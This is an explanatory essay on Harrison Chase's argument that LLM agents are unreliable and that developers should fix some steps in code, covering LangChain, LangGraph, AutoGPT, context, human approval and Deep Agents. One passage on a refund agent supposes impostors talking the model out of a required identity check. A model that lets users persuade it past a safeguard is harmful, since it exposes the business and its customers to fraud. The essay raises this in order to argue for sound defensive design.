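# Harrison Chase on why LLM agents fail and the case for controllable agents

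## What an LLM agent is, and who Harrison Chase is

An LLM agent is a computer system in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, decides at least some of the steps. A simple chatbot takes a question and returns an answer, while an agent might search a company's records, read the results, search again and then update a customer's account, with the model choosing each step. Harrison Chase, co-founder and chief executive of the San Francisco software company LangChain, has argued since 2024 that agents which choose every step are too unreliable for most business use, and that developers should set some of the steps in ordinary code. Other developers would rather let the model choose the steps, and expect better models to make the coded ones unnecessary.

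### Chase and LangChain

Chase studied statistics and computer science at Harvard. He then worked on machine learning at Kensho Technologies, a financial data company, and at Robust Intelligence, which tested machine-learning models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *估值一年翻倍！美国AI独角兽拿下20亿新融资* (2026). In October 2022 he put a Python package called langchain, perhaps 800 lines long, on his personal GitHub page. Chase recalled in *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain* (2025) that he had been going to meetups where a few people were building experimental projects with language models, and that he packaged the patterns those projects shared. ChatGPT came out a month later, and the side project quickly became popular. He and Ankush Gola founded LangChain as a company in February 2023.

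Two later products bear more directly on his argument. LangSmith, which reached beta testers in the summer of 2023, records the input and output of each model call so that developers can find where an agent went wrong and test a fix. LangGraph, released in January 2024, is a library for defining an agent's steps and the permitted moves between them. It grew out of complaints about langchain, his first product. By Chase's account, users began asking for more control around mid-2023 because langchain's ready-made components were quick to start with but got in the way when they tried to adapt them for real use.

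Chase also has a financial stake in the question. LangChain gives away its libraries, including a later one called Deep Agents for longer, more complex work, and earns its revenue from LangSmith, as Deutscher reported in *AI agent tooling provider LangChain secures $300M investment* (2026). In November 2026 the company raised $300 million at a $3 billion valuation, more than double its valuation a year earlier. CapitalG, a growth fund owned by Google's parent Alphabet, led the round. The money will go into LangSmith, which more than 7,000 organizations use by the company's count, according to Dina (2026), in *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation, led by CapitalG*. Chase told *The Wall Street Journal* at the time that "the agent's behavior is the hard part to control," a claim that may well be true but also helps LangChain sell its product.

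LangSmith works with any framework, though, so LangChain can make money from customers whether or not they set their agents' paths in advance. But it needs agents to stay hard enough to manage that companies pay for help. His claim that agents are unreliable is therefore more closely tied to his income than his advice about how to build them is. Some of his interviewers have a stake too. Huang wrote in *LangChain* that she had worked with the team since leading its first large funding round for the venture firm Sequoia Capital, and she co-hosted the 2024 podcast in which Chase set out much of his early case.

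### The agent loop and the fixed chain

A language model takes in text and puts out text. It can't search a database or send an email by itself, so the software around it has to do that. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and a description, and the model can reply with a request for one of them. The agent loop then goes like this:

1. The software sends the model the user's request, the developer's instructions and the descriptions of the tools.
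2. The model returns either a final answer or a request to run a particular tool with particular inputs.
3. If the model has requested a tool, the software runs it and adds the result to the record of the conversation.
4. The software calls the model again with the longer record, and keeps going until the model replies without requesting a tool or the run hits a limit.

In an example from *Agents*, a page of LangChain's developer documentation, a user asks which wireless headphones are most popular and whether the shop has them. The model requests a product search, which returns five products with the WH-1000XM5 at the top. It then requests a stock check on that product, which shows ten units, and writes the answer. No programmer had specified that a stock check should follow the search. Chase explained in *How to think about agent frameworks* (2025) that agents of this type differ only in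 their model, instructions and tools.

In a fixed chain, a programmer sets the order of the steps beforehand. A common example is a chain that answers questions from a collection of documents. The model turns the question into a search query, the software retrieves some documents, and the model writes an answer from them. Every question goes through the same steps, and the model's output never determines which step comes next.

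If the chain's first query returns nothing useful, the model still has to answer from those documents. A model running in a loop could detect the bad results and try a better query. But the loop, unlike the chain, doesn't guarantee that a search happens. The model might search three times, or skip the search and answer from what it learned in training.

### How much the model decides

In LangChain's *What is an agent?*, published in June 2024, Chase defines an agent as a program that "uses an LLM to decide the control flow of an application." Control flow is the order in which a program's steps run and the rules that determine which step comes next. An LLM "decides" in this sense if its output determines the next step, regardless of how the model produces that output.

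He conceded that this definition includes systems few people would call agents. A program in which a model reads a message and sends it down one of two paths would qualify. So he adopted a suggestion from Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, to stop arguing about which systems are true agents and talk about how "agentic" each one is.

The router, near the bottom of Chase's scale, makes a single choice of that kind, such as whether a customer's message should go to refunds or technical support. In what he calls a state machine, which is higher up, the model makes several choices, including whether to continue or finish. The system can therefore loop, but the developer has still defined the steps and the allowed moves. In an autonomous agent, at the top of the scale, the model also decides which steps are available. His example was Voyager, a system that played the video game Minecraft by writing its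 own tools, storing them and reusing them later.

LangChain still uses this definition. In *What is an AI agent?*, Ou (2026) sorts systems by how much control the model has over three decisions: what each step outputs, which step comes next, and which steps are available. In a fixed chain, the model controls only the outputs. In a router, it also has some control over the next step, and in a fully autonomous agent it controls all three.

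Chase wanted LangChain to serve the middle of this range. In Sequoia Capital's 2024 podcast *LangChain’s Harrison Chase on Building the Orchestration Layer for AI Agents*, he described customers who wanted something more flexible than a chain and more constrained than an autonomous agent. He used the term "cognitive architecture" for the flow of data, code and model calls between a user's input and the output. Both a chain and a bare agent loop have one, but he favored architectures specific to a business, with its own checks and branches built in.

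In December 2024 Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, drew a sharper distinction in *Building effective agents*. They defined workflows as systems in which models and tools run along "predefined code paths", and agents as systems in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". They called both kinds agentic systems. Chase adopted the distinction in April 2025. He preferred it to OpenAI's definition of agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", because he found OpenAI's too vague to help anyone build something.

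The two schemes classify some systems differently. Schluntz and Zhang count routing as a workflow because code fixes every branch, while Chase's definition makes a router slightly agentic. They also use "workflow" for a design in which a central model breaks up a task as it goes and hands the pieces to other models, though this looks much like a model directing its own process. These borderline cases matter little, since workflows and agents can be freely combined. Chase wrote that nearly all the systems he sees in production combine them, and he suggested replacing the single model calls in Anthropic's workflow diagrams with whole agents.

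### Graphs

Programmers often draw such systems as graphs, with boxes (nodes) for the steps and arrows (edges) for the permitted moves between them. LangChain's chains were already graphs, but their arrows never led back to an earlier step. The company's launch post, *LangGraph* (2024), explains that it built LangGraph largely to allow these cycles, because an agent has to be able to return to earlier steps.

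A LangGraph program keeps a shared state, a set of named values that every node can read and update. Each node is ordinary code that may or may not call a model. It receives the state and returns its changes. For each value, the developer chooses whether a change replaces the old value or adds to it. For instance, a new answer might replace the previous one, while each new action is added to a list.

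Edges come in two main kinds. A normal edge from node A to node B means that B always runs after A finishes. A conditional edge has a function that checks what has just happened and returns a label. The developer supplies a table that matches each label to the next node. The function can rely on a model's output. The run stops when it reaches a special end node.

The document-answering chain has a search node, an answer node and a normal edge between them. The developer can replace that edge with a conditional one, where a model judges whether the documents are good enough. If they are, the program moves on to the answer; otherwise, it searches again with a new query. The graph then has a cycle, and the model makes one decision. The developer can still be sure that the program will search at least once before answering.

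The agent loop is also a small graph. One node calls the model and another runs the tools. A normal edge leads from the tools back to the model. After the model node, a conditional edge sends the program to the tools if the model's output contains a tool request, and ends the run if it doesn't. LangChain's current standard agent has this structure, according to the reference page for LangChain's *create_agent*. A developer who wants more control can change the graph, for example by making one tool always run first or by adding a step where a person approves each tool call. LangChain's launch post mentioned both as changes that users had requested. Developers can also cap the length of a run. The default cap in recent versions is 10,007 rounds of steps, according to LangChain's *Graph API*, so anyone who wants a tight limit has to set it.

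Drawing a system as a graph therefore tells you very little about how much freedom the model has. Chase made this point in 2025 after OpenAI, in its guide to building agents, criticized graph frameworks as cumbersome for dynamic, complex work. He replied that OpenAI's own kind of agent could be written as a graph and would be just as flexible. He was technically right, but the underlying dispute is over who chooses the steps, the developer while writing the code or the model while it runs.

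### AutoGPT

AutoGPT made the second option famous. Toran Bruce Richards released the open-source program on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. A user typed in a goal in ordinary English, and AutoGPT tried to work out the steps and carry them out. Richards's original demonstration was of an AI meant to develop and run businesses to increase the user's net worth.

The program ran on an agent loop. Chen read through the code that spring for *Exploring Autonomous Agents* and used the example of planning a unicorn-themed birthday party for someone's daughter. In each round, the program sent the model the goal, as much of the history as would fit, and a list of available commands, which included reading and writing files and running code. The model sent back its reasoning and the next command in a fixed format, and another model call could review whether the proposed action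 was a good one. By default, the program then paused for the user to approve the step, as Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy* described, but an optional "continuous mode" let it run without approvals.

Very little of this was new. AutoGPT used existing models, and LangChain already had an agent class that ran on the same basic loop. LangChain compared the two in April 2023 and attributed the main differences to AutoGPT's more open-ended and longer-running goals. A long run produces more history than a model can take in at once, so AutoGPT stored its past steps and searched them for the relevant ones. Like LangChain's agent, it planned only one step ahead. BabyAGI, a similar project released a few days later, drew up a list of tasks and revised it after each one.

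AutoGPT drew attention because it seemed to promise that people could give it an aim instead of a series of instructions. Anyone with some technical skill and an OpenAI account could try it, and it went to the top of the trending lists on GitHub and Twitter. By 21 April, less than a month after its release, it had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, according to Sequoia Capital, more than the programming language Go. Chase later said the hype around agents began with AutoGPT. He remembered a lull from late that summer until the new year, after it had become clear that such an unconstrained design didn't suit the specific jobs businesses wanted done.

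## Chase's case for agents whose path the developer partly fixes

Chase had doubts about unconstrained agents well before that lull ended. In November 2023 OpenAI released GPTs and the Assistants API, two products for building agents around a model running in a loop. Chase (2023) wrote in *OpenAI's Bet on a Cognitive Architecture* that the loop wasn't reliable enough for serious applications, and that OpenAI was betting its problems would go away over time. Many of the "autonomous agents" he did find useful followed steps their developers had laid out. GPT-Researcher, an open-source program that writes research reports, split a question into smaller ones, collected links for each, summarized them and combined the summaries, always in that order. Sweep, a coding assistant, searched the code, made a plan, carried it out and checked the result. If the check failed, it made a new plan.

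### Planning in a loop

A model running in a loop has to plan even when it isn't asked for a plan, because each time the software calls it, it has to work out the best next step from everything that has happened so far. Language models weren't yet good enough to do this reliably, Chase said in *What's next for AI agents ft. LangChain's Harrison Chase*, a talk at Sequoia Capital's AI Ascent event in San Francisco on 20 March 2024. Developers were compensating with extra steps, such as asking for a plan at the start or a check of the work at the end.

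Some developers designed the whole sequence of steps themselves. Chase's example was AlphaCodium, a system for solving programming problems. Its model writes tests, writes a solution, runs the tests, and then repeats the process with more tests. The engineers of such a system do much of the planning in advance, and Chase called relying on them "a little bit of a crutch." He asked the audience whether planning aids were "short-term hacks or long-term necessary components", and said he didn't know.

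By June he had firmer views. On Sequoia Capital's podcast he said that AutoGPT had been too general and unconstrained for businesses, which had rules to follow and preferred ways of doing things. He also named two technical problems with the loop. Models were bad at long-term planning and at recognizing when they had finished. A model might write a five-step plan, do the first step and report that the job was done. Or it might find an answer in poor search results and return it without checking it.

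Developers had general fixes for both problems. To make a model follow its plan, they could ask for the plan in a separate call and then have code go through the items one at a time. To catch a bad answer, they could ask the model to review its work in another call. But Chase (2024) wrote in *Planning for Agents*, published that July, that these fixes were often too general for real products. The agents he saw in use had steps designed for a particular job. AlphaCodium's sequence, for instance, would not help write an essay.

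Chase said long tasks are hard for a model because it has to account for a distant goal when choosing its next action, and because the results of its earlier actions pile up in the text it reads and can distract it. He acknowledged that nobody could measure planning well, and he described the common view that models couldn't handle real-world tasks as anecdotal.

### Why fix a step if models are improving?

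Pat Grady, one of the podcast's hosts, asked Chase whether hard-coded designs were only a stopgap. Chase said that if models became really good at planning, the best design might be a bare loop with every constraint written into the prompt. He expected models to improve, but not enough to make the loop the best way to do everything.

His first reason was efficiency. If one step always follows another, code can run them in order, and the developer needn't pay for a model call to choose the next step. His second reason was certainty. A model's output varies from run to run, and a large company may need to know that a required step will happen every time. If the rule is only in the prompt, the model may ignore it or apply it incorrectly.

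Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refunds and requires an identity check before any payment. If the developer puts this rule in the prompt and the model obeys it 99% of the time, the agent will break it about 100 times in 10,000 requests. In his 2025 conference talk *3 ingredients for building reliable enterprise agents*, Chase guessed that a model might keep to an order set in the prompt "like 90% of the time", which would mean about 1,000 breaches. Both percentages are illustrative, and the true rate will depend on the model and the rule.

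If the developer instead draws a fixed edge from the start of the program to the identity check, and leaves no other route to the payment tool, the check runs all 10,000 times. A model can still read the complaint, look up the order and write the reply, but it doesn't control whether the check runs.

The check itself can still be wrong, though. Suppose 200 of the requests come from impostors and the check wrongly passes 5% of them. With the fixed edge, 10 impostors get through. With the prompted rule, about 12 do, because the model skips the check for 2 and the check passes about 10 of the others. So if the model skips checks at random, fixing the order prevents only 2 of the 12 wrongful approvals, and the shop would do better to improve the check.

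But the model may not skip checks at random. Impostors have a strong motive to talk it out of the check, and if half of them succeeded, about 105 would get through. With a fixed edge, the check runs whatever the impostor says. This seems to me the best argument for putting a rule in code, and it applies most clearly to rules that are short, known in advance and seriously harmful to break.

Chase also wrote in April 2025 that some systems have to be predictable to satisfy regulators or earn users' trust, and that predictability and reliability often go together but aren't the same thing. For example, the refund agent with a fixed edge will predictably check identity but may still refund the wrong amount.

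Chase acknowledged on the podcast that custom designs take more engineering and trial and error than a bare loop. Fixed steps also handle only the cases the developer thought of. A customer who has lost access to the email address on the account may fail the identity check every time, even if their claim is valid, until someone adds a branch for that case.

### What models would absorb

In 2024, Chase distinguished general planning from planning specific to a company. He expected elaborate general-purpose designs, such as the added planning and review steps, to disappear as AI developers trained those behaviors into their models. This had already happened with ReAct, a technique in which the prompt tells the model to reason before each action. Early agents needed it, but by mid-2024 many developers had dropped the explicit reasoning step because models no longer needed it.

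But Chase said some company-specific planning was "never going to be in the models", because it consisted of a firm's own processes and ideas about how to do a job. He thought this planning could also give a company an advantage over its competitors. In 2025 he gave the example of customer support, which Airbnb, Klarna and Rakuten all handle differently. He wrote that a plain loop would probably be enough only where the model had trained on plenty of data from the same task or a very similar one.

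This shows that someone has to tell the model how the company works, but not that they have to do it in code, since a shop can write its refund policy in a prompt. Chase partly accepted this in *Planning for Agents*, where he expected both prompts and custom designs to last and thought prompts might be enough for simple tasks. For complex ones, he thought code could be faster, more reliable and easier to debug. His case for code therefore rests on efficiency and certainty, which both matter less as models get cheaper and follow instructions more consistently. By January 2026, he was reporting in Sequoia's *Context Engineering Our Way to Long-Horizon Agents* that much of the task-specific detail had moved out of graphs and into tools and written instructions.

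Chase had little data to support the forecast or show the benefits of custom designs. Sonya Huang, the podcast's other host, said a Princeton coding agent could solve 12.5% of a set of GitHub issues, which are bug reports and requests from software projects, compared with 3.8% for a simpler system that only retrieved relevant material. She asked how close customers' agents were to being dependable enough for public use. Chase replied that the Princeton agent was fairly general, and that v0, a tool from the company Vercel that generates code for web pages, was probably much more reliable than 12.5%. He also mentioned agents deployed by the search company Elastic. "I don't have the exact numbers on reliability," he said, but he added that they were reliable enough to ship.

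That is weak evidence for fixed paths. A company's decision to release an agent suggests that the agent is useful. But v0 and Elastic's agents also had narrower jobs than fixing bugs across many unfamiliar projects, and a narrower job is easier with or without a fixed path. Separating the two effects would require testing the same model on the same task in both designs.

### Context

In April 2025 Chase shifted attention from the model's planning to the material developers give it. An agent performs badly because a model call goes wrong, he wrote, and a model call goes wrong either because the model isn't good enough or because it has the wrong context or too little of it. In LangChain's experience, the problem was "very frequently" the context. He gave no count, but he did list the usual causes:

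- incomplete or very short instructions from the developer
- a vague request from the user
- missing tools
- poor descriptions of the tools
- failure to pass in the right context
- badly formatted results from tools

If the refund agent never receives the purchase date, for example, it can't tell whether the customer is within the 30-day limit. A stronger model might notice that the date is missing and ask for it, but it couldn't work out the date by itself. Chase made a similar point in 2024, when he recommended checking that the model had enough information before changing the system's design.

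Fixing the steps gives the developer more control over what the model reads, because each step can add to the context for the next. The developer decides which data goes into each call in a workflow, while the model's choices determine much of it in a loop. Chase said in the January 2026 interview that a developer can't know what the context will be at step 14, because the 13 steps before it could have added anything.

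In his 2023 post on OpenAI, Chase used the example of an agent that answers questions from a database. The agent needs to know which tables the database contains. The developer can give the model a tool that lists the tables and leave the model to call it, which Chase called pulling context. Or the code can fetch the list beforehand and put it in the prompt, which he called pushing. Pushing guarantees that the model has the list when it writes its first query. He reported that the most reliable agents he saw got a lot of their context through pushing, even when they used a loop for everything else.

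Chase admitted that LangChain's own early products were badly designed by this standard. The logic that ran its ready-made agent's steps and assembled the text for each call to the model was inside the package, so a developer who wanted to see or change it had to go into LangChain's source code. He wrote that such packages tend to accumulate settings, and that he didn't think they were good enough for building reliable agents "yet (and maybe ever)". He criticized OpenAI's competing Agents SDK on the same grounds and presented LangGraph as the remedy.

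Chase's diagnosis supports controlling the model's context more than controlling its steps. A developer can correct most of the causes he lists without setting a path, by writing fuller instructions, adding a tool, describing the tools better or cleaning up their results. Even when a request is vague, the model may only need to ask a question. Fixed steps help mainly when the model needs a particular piece of information and can't be relied on to fetch it.

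In March 2026, Chase put the point more strongly, telling VentureBeat that when agents fail, "they mess up because they don't have the right context". This leaves out weak models, which he had accepted as another cause a year earlier. The claim is also hard to test, because after almost any failure someone can think of another instruction that might have prevented it.

### Human review

Chase also wants people to be able to step in while an agent works. In *Introducing ambient agents*, Chase (2025) described agents that start work in response to events, such as an incoming email, without waiting for a user's message. He had built one to handle his own email. It could notify him about a document that needed his signature, ask whether he wanted to attend a conference, or draft a reply. He could approve the draft, edit it or tell the agent what to change.

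For actions that are "dangerous" enough, he suggested writing a human review into the code as a fixed step, like the identity check, so that the agent can't act without it. In the 2025 AI Ascent talk published as Sequoia's *LIVE*, he used refunds as an example and said that a company would definitely want a person to approve some of them at first. LangGraph supports this by saving the program's state after each step, so the run can stop before the payment, wait a minute or a day for an answer, and continue from the same place.

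Approval doesn't require a graph, however. Van Johnson (2026), in *Laravel Magazine*, described a similar feature in a toolkit for the web framework Laravel. The developer marks a tool as needing approval, and the agent pauses whenever the model requests it. A reviewer can approve a refund, deny it with a reason the model will see, or reduce the amount. The model can otherwise choose its own steps, so a developer who prefers the loop can also require approval.

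Saved states also let a person go back. In *UX for Agents, Part 2*, Chase (2024) wrote that if an agent went wrong at step 4 of 10, the user should be able to return to step 4 and correct it. He suggested three ways to correct a bad tool request. The user can type the right request and continue as if the model had made it, tell the model what was wrong and have it try again, or change its instructions and rerun the step without showing it the mistake. He called this being "on the loop", because the person inspects and redirects the work without approving every step. He said Devin, a coding agent released in March 2024, had a similar feature.

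Rewinding restores the program's record of the task, but it can't recall an email or refund that has already been sent. It suits software work, where earlier versions of the code are easy to restore, and Chase thought this was one reason agents had become popular there first. For payments and messages, the person has to intervene before the agent sends them.

Chase's 2025 conference talk included a formula for deciding whether an agent is worth using. If *p* is the chance that it succeeds, *V* the value of a success, *L* the loss from a failure and *C* the cost of running it, the agent is worthwhile when

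*pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* > *C*

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the refund agent is right 97% of the time, each success saves $6 of staff time, each mistake costs $250 and each run costs 50 cents. The agent then loses an average of $2.18 per request. If a reviewer catches enough mistakes to lower the average cost of a mistake to $50, the agent gains $3.82 per request before the cost of the reviewer's time. If that time costs more than $3.82 per request, the agent loses money again.

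At AI Ascent in 2024, Chase said people were still necessary because agents weren't very reliable, but warned that an agent that needed them too often wasn't doing much useful work. Answering a question after the 2025 talk, he said more bluntly that putting a person in the loop at every step "doesn't provide any value", because each step is so small. He recommended having the agent do a large piece of work and hand over a first draft, as a junior lawyer might with a contract. The person then has something worth reviewing and can still reject it before anyone acts on it.

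## The case for letting the model choose the path, and how Chase's view changed

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* (2025) also recommends human approval for risky actions, such as large refunds, payments and canceled orders, until the agent has proved reliable. But OpenAI would let the model choose much more of the path than Chase did at the time.

### Tasks whose steps nobody can list

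OpenAI recommends agents for work that ordinary automation handles badly because the work takes judgment, has rules that have become too tangled to maintain, or relies on information in free text. For example, a conventional program for detecting payment fraud flags only transactions that meet preset criteria. An agent can notice that something about a payment is odd and look further, even if nobody has written a rule for that pattern.

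Refund approval is another of OpenAI's examples. A customer may say that a flood delayed the parcel, or that a gift was broken when the recipient opened it, and no developer can write a branch for every story. But the identity check should run in every case, so a refund agent may need a fixed first step and a model that chooses the later steps.

Research is even harder to plan. According to LangChain's *Open Deep Research*, the best strategy for a request is hard to know in advance. Comparing two products usually takes a search on each and then a synthesis, while other requests need different strategies. The best strategy can also change with the results. If the first search shows that the maker has discontinued one of the products, it may make sense to look for its replacement. A developer who fixes the path has to foresee that discovery and add a branch for it, whereas a model in a loop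 can read the result and search again.

A company that uses a loop still has to supply its own rules. OpenAI suggests putting them in the model's instructions by turning support scripts and policy documents into numbered steps, with alternatives for cases such as missing information. The company can then change a rule by editing a sentence.

The model may still misapply that sentence, so OpenAI adds checks that it calls guardrails. For example, a developer can rate each tool by whether it changes records, whether anyone can reverse its effects and how much money is at stake. The software then pauses before running a high-risk tool, so even OpenAI leaves some decisions to code.

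### Structure that better models outgrow

Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on o1, the company's first reasoning model, made a broader argument against hand-built designs in a June 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. He predicted that much of what developers were building around models would be "washed away by scale".

Brown said this had already happened once. Before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, developers got a similar effect by writing code that called an ordinary model many times. Once reasoning models arrived, developers could simply ask them the question, and in many ways the extra calls made the results worse. Brown expected the same to happen to the scaffolding developers were building around reasoning models, and to the routers that choose which model handles a request.

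A fixed path could hold back a better model. Suppose a research program always splits a question into three parts and searches once for each. That may help a weak model that would otherwise stop after one search. A stronger model might be able to work out how many searches each question needs, whether one or ten, but the code would still make it run three.

Martin (2025), who built LangChain's open-source research agent, connected this problem to the "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Sutton claims that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have outperformed other methods by a large margin. One of Martin's examples is computer vision, where researchers spent decades hand-designing the features that programs should look for in an image, but programs that learned their own features eventually did better.

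Latent Space's *In the Matter of OpenAI vs LangGraph* (2025) describes the same thing happening to agents. People who work closely with the big AI companies have seen a new model make hundreds of hours of work on hand-tuned workflows obsolete overnight. OpenAI's and Google's research agents, and later the products Bolt and Manus, succeeded with very little workflow engineering. Hyung Won Chung, another OpenAI researcher, had noted that added structure helps in the short term but tends to lose out as models scale up.

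Some structure lasts longer, though. Latent Space also pointed out that AlphaCodium's fixed sequence of writing and running tests, released in January 2024, was still useful that November, after o1 had come out. This is probably because running a test shows whether the code works, which even a strong programmer can't always tell by thinking. But a model in a loop can run tests too, so the example is better evidence for testing than for a fixed order.

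The bitter lesson is also much more convincing when applied to general problem-solving methods than to a company's rules. A model can't learn from more computation alone that a particular shop allows refunds for 30 days. Brown accepted something close to this, saying that companies' own data often wouldn't end up in the general model. He thought further training on that data was worth looking into, because the data would still be useful when a better model came out. So he and Chase agreed that the company has to supply this knowledge.

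Brown also said scaffolding was worth using if it improved a product now, but that developers shouldn't spend six months on something they might throw away in six months. That's sensible, since a company choosing a design today can't use next year's model.

### Chase's reply to OpenAI

OpenAI's guide also contained a short attack on graph frameworks. Some of them, OpenAI wrote, make developers define every branch and loop in advance, which becomes "cumbersome and challenging as workflows grow more dynamic and complex." It offered its own Agents SDK as a more flexible, "code-first" alternative. Chase replied in April 2025 that OpenAI had mixed up three separate questions:

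- Does the developer describe the program's structure for a framework to run (a declarative style), or write out the instructions in order (an imperative one)?
- Does the package provide a ready-made agent, or lower-level parts for building one?
- Does code choose the path, as in a workflow, or does the model, as in an agent?

He called LangGraph a blend of the declarative and imperative styles. The developer declares how the nodes and edges connect, but each node and edge is an ordinary Python or TypeScript function. He considered the Agents SDK neither declarative nor imperative, because it mainly provides a ready-made agent with the logic hidden inside. He argued that OpenAI's complaint about dynamic work applies to workflows rather than to graphs in general, since a graph can also describe a loop.

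OpenAI's own guide supports him on this, since three pages before its criticism it says that developers can model systems of several agents as graphs. But OpenAI also had a practical point, because if a developer uses a graph to fix most of the path, someone has to maintain all those branches. Chase made a similar complaint about visual workflow builders that October, writing that complex tasks soon turn into a mess of nodes and edges on the screen. He recommended writing such workflows in code instead.

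He also pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic both tell developers to use simpler designs where they suffice. Anthropic recommends the simplest solution possible, which may mean no agent or workflow, because agents and workflows often produce better results but cost more and respond more slowly. It recommends workflows for well-defined tasks and agents where flexibility matters more. OpenAI says that if a task doesn't clearly meet its criteria for an agent, "a deterministic solution may suffice." More recently, InfoQ's *The Evolution of Agentic Harnesses* similarly advised choosing the least complex design that is reliable, fast and cheap enough.

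Loops and workflows are simple in different ways. A loop takes less code, and the developer doesn't have to work out the steps. A workflow can run in fewer ways, so it's easier to test and explain. A small company that wants a research assistant may care more about how easy the system is to build, while a bank that has to explain its payment decisions may care more about how easy it is to test and explain.

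Chase acknowledged that the loop already worked in some products, including OpenAI's Deep Research and the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. He attributed their success to models trained on similar tasks, and suspected that the training tasks had to match the product's tasks very closely. He cited a post by Ben Hylak, who complained that new models were awful in the code editor Cursor but amazing outside it, because AI companies were optimizing them for the terminal, where programmers type commands. One complaint is weak evidence, but if Hylak was right, even two ways of writing code could differ enough to affect how well a model performs.

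### How Chase came round to the loop

By the summer of 2025, LangChain had noticed that Claude Code, Deep Research and Manus were all becoming popular and shared the same basic design, a model running in a loop. People were also using Claude Code for more than coding. Chase (2025) wrote in *Deep Agents* that he had spent a weekend working on a package that would make the features behind Claude Code's success available for other work.

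Chase still saw a use for workflows. *Not Another Workflow Builder* (Chase, 2025), published in October, the day after OpenAI launched a visual workflow builder, recommended simple agents for simple problems and workflows written in code for complex ones. He expected visual builders to lose users to both. Better models would let simple agents handle harder problems, and as AI made code easier to write, more people would be able to use it for the rest.

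OpenAI later announced, in a June 2026 update to *Introducing AgentKit* (2025), that its Agent Builder tool would be unavailable from 30 November. It directed users to the Agents SDK for workflows that should continue as code, and to an agent product in ChatGPT for work better suited to written instructions. Chase had predicted this split, although OpenAI may have had other reasons for closing the tool.

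The biggest change in his view appeared in Sequoia's January 2026 interview. He said a model running in a loop had always been the idea behind agents, and that AutoGPT had been "basically this." But neither the models nor the harnesses, the software that runs the loop and supplies its tools and context, had been good enough. Both had since improved, he said, and long-running agents were finally starting to work. He noticed the improvement around June or July 2025, while many programmers noticed it that winter with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

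In 2024 Chase blamed AutoGPT's failure largely on its lack of constraints, and he doubted that models would improve enough to make the loop the best design for everything. But in Sequoia Capital's podcast that year, he also expected GPT-5 to overtake some of what developers had built, and he allowed that very good planners might need only a bare loop. Still, the loop became useful for more work, and sooner, than his advice suggested.

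Chase was right that companies would still have to explain how they do things, though they now put more of that explanation into tools and instructions than into graphs. He said the systems are just as complex as before, but the complexity is "in natural language". For example, a refund policy that might once have needed several branches can now be a page of text and a refund tool.

Letting the model choose the path makes an agent's behavior harder to predict. A developer can read a branch in code and know when it will run, but has to run the agent to find out how the model applies written instructions. Chase said that developers therefore have to revise an agent's instructions far more often than they would revise code.

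He also didn't claim that these agents were dependable enough to work alone, and he still considered first drafts their best use. A coding agent, for example, usually proposes a change for a programmer to review. When the first-line AI at Klarna, the payments company, can't help a customer, a human employee takes over and a longer-running agent prepares a report on what has happened so far. The employee then has a chance to catch any mistakes in the report before they affect the customer.

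### What Deep Agents adds to the loop

Deep Agents keeps the loop and adds several ways to manage the record of a long task, which can otherwise grow until search results obscure the plan.

One is a planning tool, which lets the model write a to-do list and update it. The tool does nothing with the list, so Chase called it "basically a no-op" (an instruction with no effect). But writing the list puts the plan back into the text the model reads, which helps with the old problem of the model doing the first step and declaring the job finished. No code makes the model complete every item.

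The agent can also read and write files, which it can use to keep notes. If a search returns a very long document, the software can save it as a file and let the model look up the parts it needs. The original package used a virtual file system, which stores files as part of the program's data. The model can read and edit those files but can't run code in them.

Subagents are separate agents that the main agent can start for part of a task. Each has its own loop and its own record, and returns only its final answer to the main agent. Suppose an agent comparing two heat pumps assigns each pump to a different subagent. If each subagent reads 50,000 words and returns 500, the main agent reads 1,000 words of findings instead of 100,000.

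But subagents introduce a new kind of failure. LangChain found that a subagent would sometimes do a lot of work and then, in its final message, just tell the main agent to see the work above. The main agent couldn't see that work because it received only the final message. Developers can reduce such failures by telling subagents to put all their findings in the final answer. Instructions like these help explain why the prompts in some harnesses run to hundreds of lines.

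Compaction shortens the record if it still grows too long. Before calling the model, the software checks the record's length and, if necessary, replaces older messages with a summary. It can save the full messages in a file in case the summary leaves out something the model needs later.

Developers can add their own code at several points in the loop, including before each model call and around each tool call. They can also enforce the refund agent's identity check this way, by wrapping the refund tool in code that blocks it until the check has passed. The model can still choose every other step. For a single rule like this, the developer gets the certainty Chase wanted from fixed paths without drawing a graph.

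A harness is also human-designed structure, so Brown's prediction may apply to it too. Chase said in January that some of the harness might go away. Compaction, for example, was still "very manual" because the harness's author decided how it worked. Anthropic had tried letting the model decide when to compact its own record, but Chase hadn't seen many people use that.

### When Chase still recommends structure

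Chase now thinks most developers should begin with a general harness. In a 2026 talk, published by Sequoia Capital as *Owning Your Intelligence Starts With the Harness*, he called this the easiest and quickest way to start. Developers can add checks and other constraints once they know what they want the agent to do well. The less that task resembles the ones in the model's training, the more customization he expects it to need, which may extend to a complete custom architecture.

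A task can also be unfamiliar to a model overall but have familiar parts. Chase's example was legal work, which he thought called for a custom harness. But a legal agent still has to edit files, and the leading models have been trained extensively to do that. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models learned to do it in different ways, so Deep Agents gives each one the editing tool that suits it. AI companies disclose little about how they train their models, so developers often can't tell how close their task is to that training. They have to test the general harness on their own task and see where it fails.

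Predictability is a separate reason for structure. Chase said that many of LangChain's customers in financial services need predictability. When the company shows them something like Deep Agents, he said, they find it "way too scary" and ask for a custom design they can control. He didn't describe any loss or failed trial, so his account is evidence of what these firms want, not of how often such agents go wrong. Their worry is still reasonable, because even if better training reduces the need for structure on unfamiliar tasks, as it should, a bank may still need a guarantee that a particular step will run.

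*3 Years of Graph Engineering with LangGraph* (Runkle and Chase, July 2026) gives examples of both designs. LangChain first built its deep research agents as predefined graphs, then moved them to a loop because the planning, searching and reading were too hard to lay out in advance. GPT Researcher made the same move, replacing its graph with Deep Agents. In 2023, Chase had cited GPT Researcher as a useful agent that followed a fixed sequence of steps.

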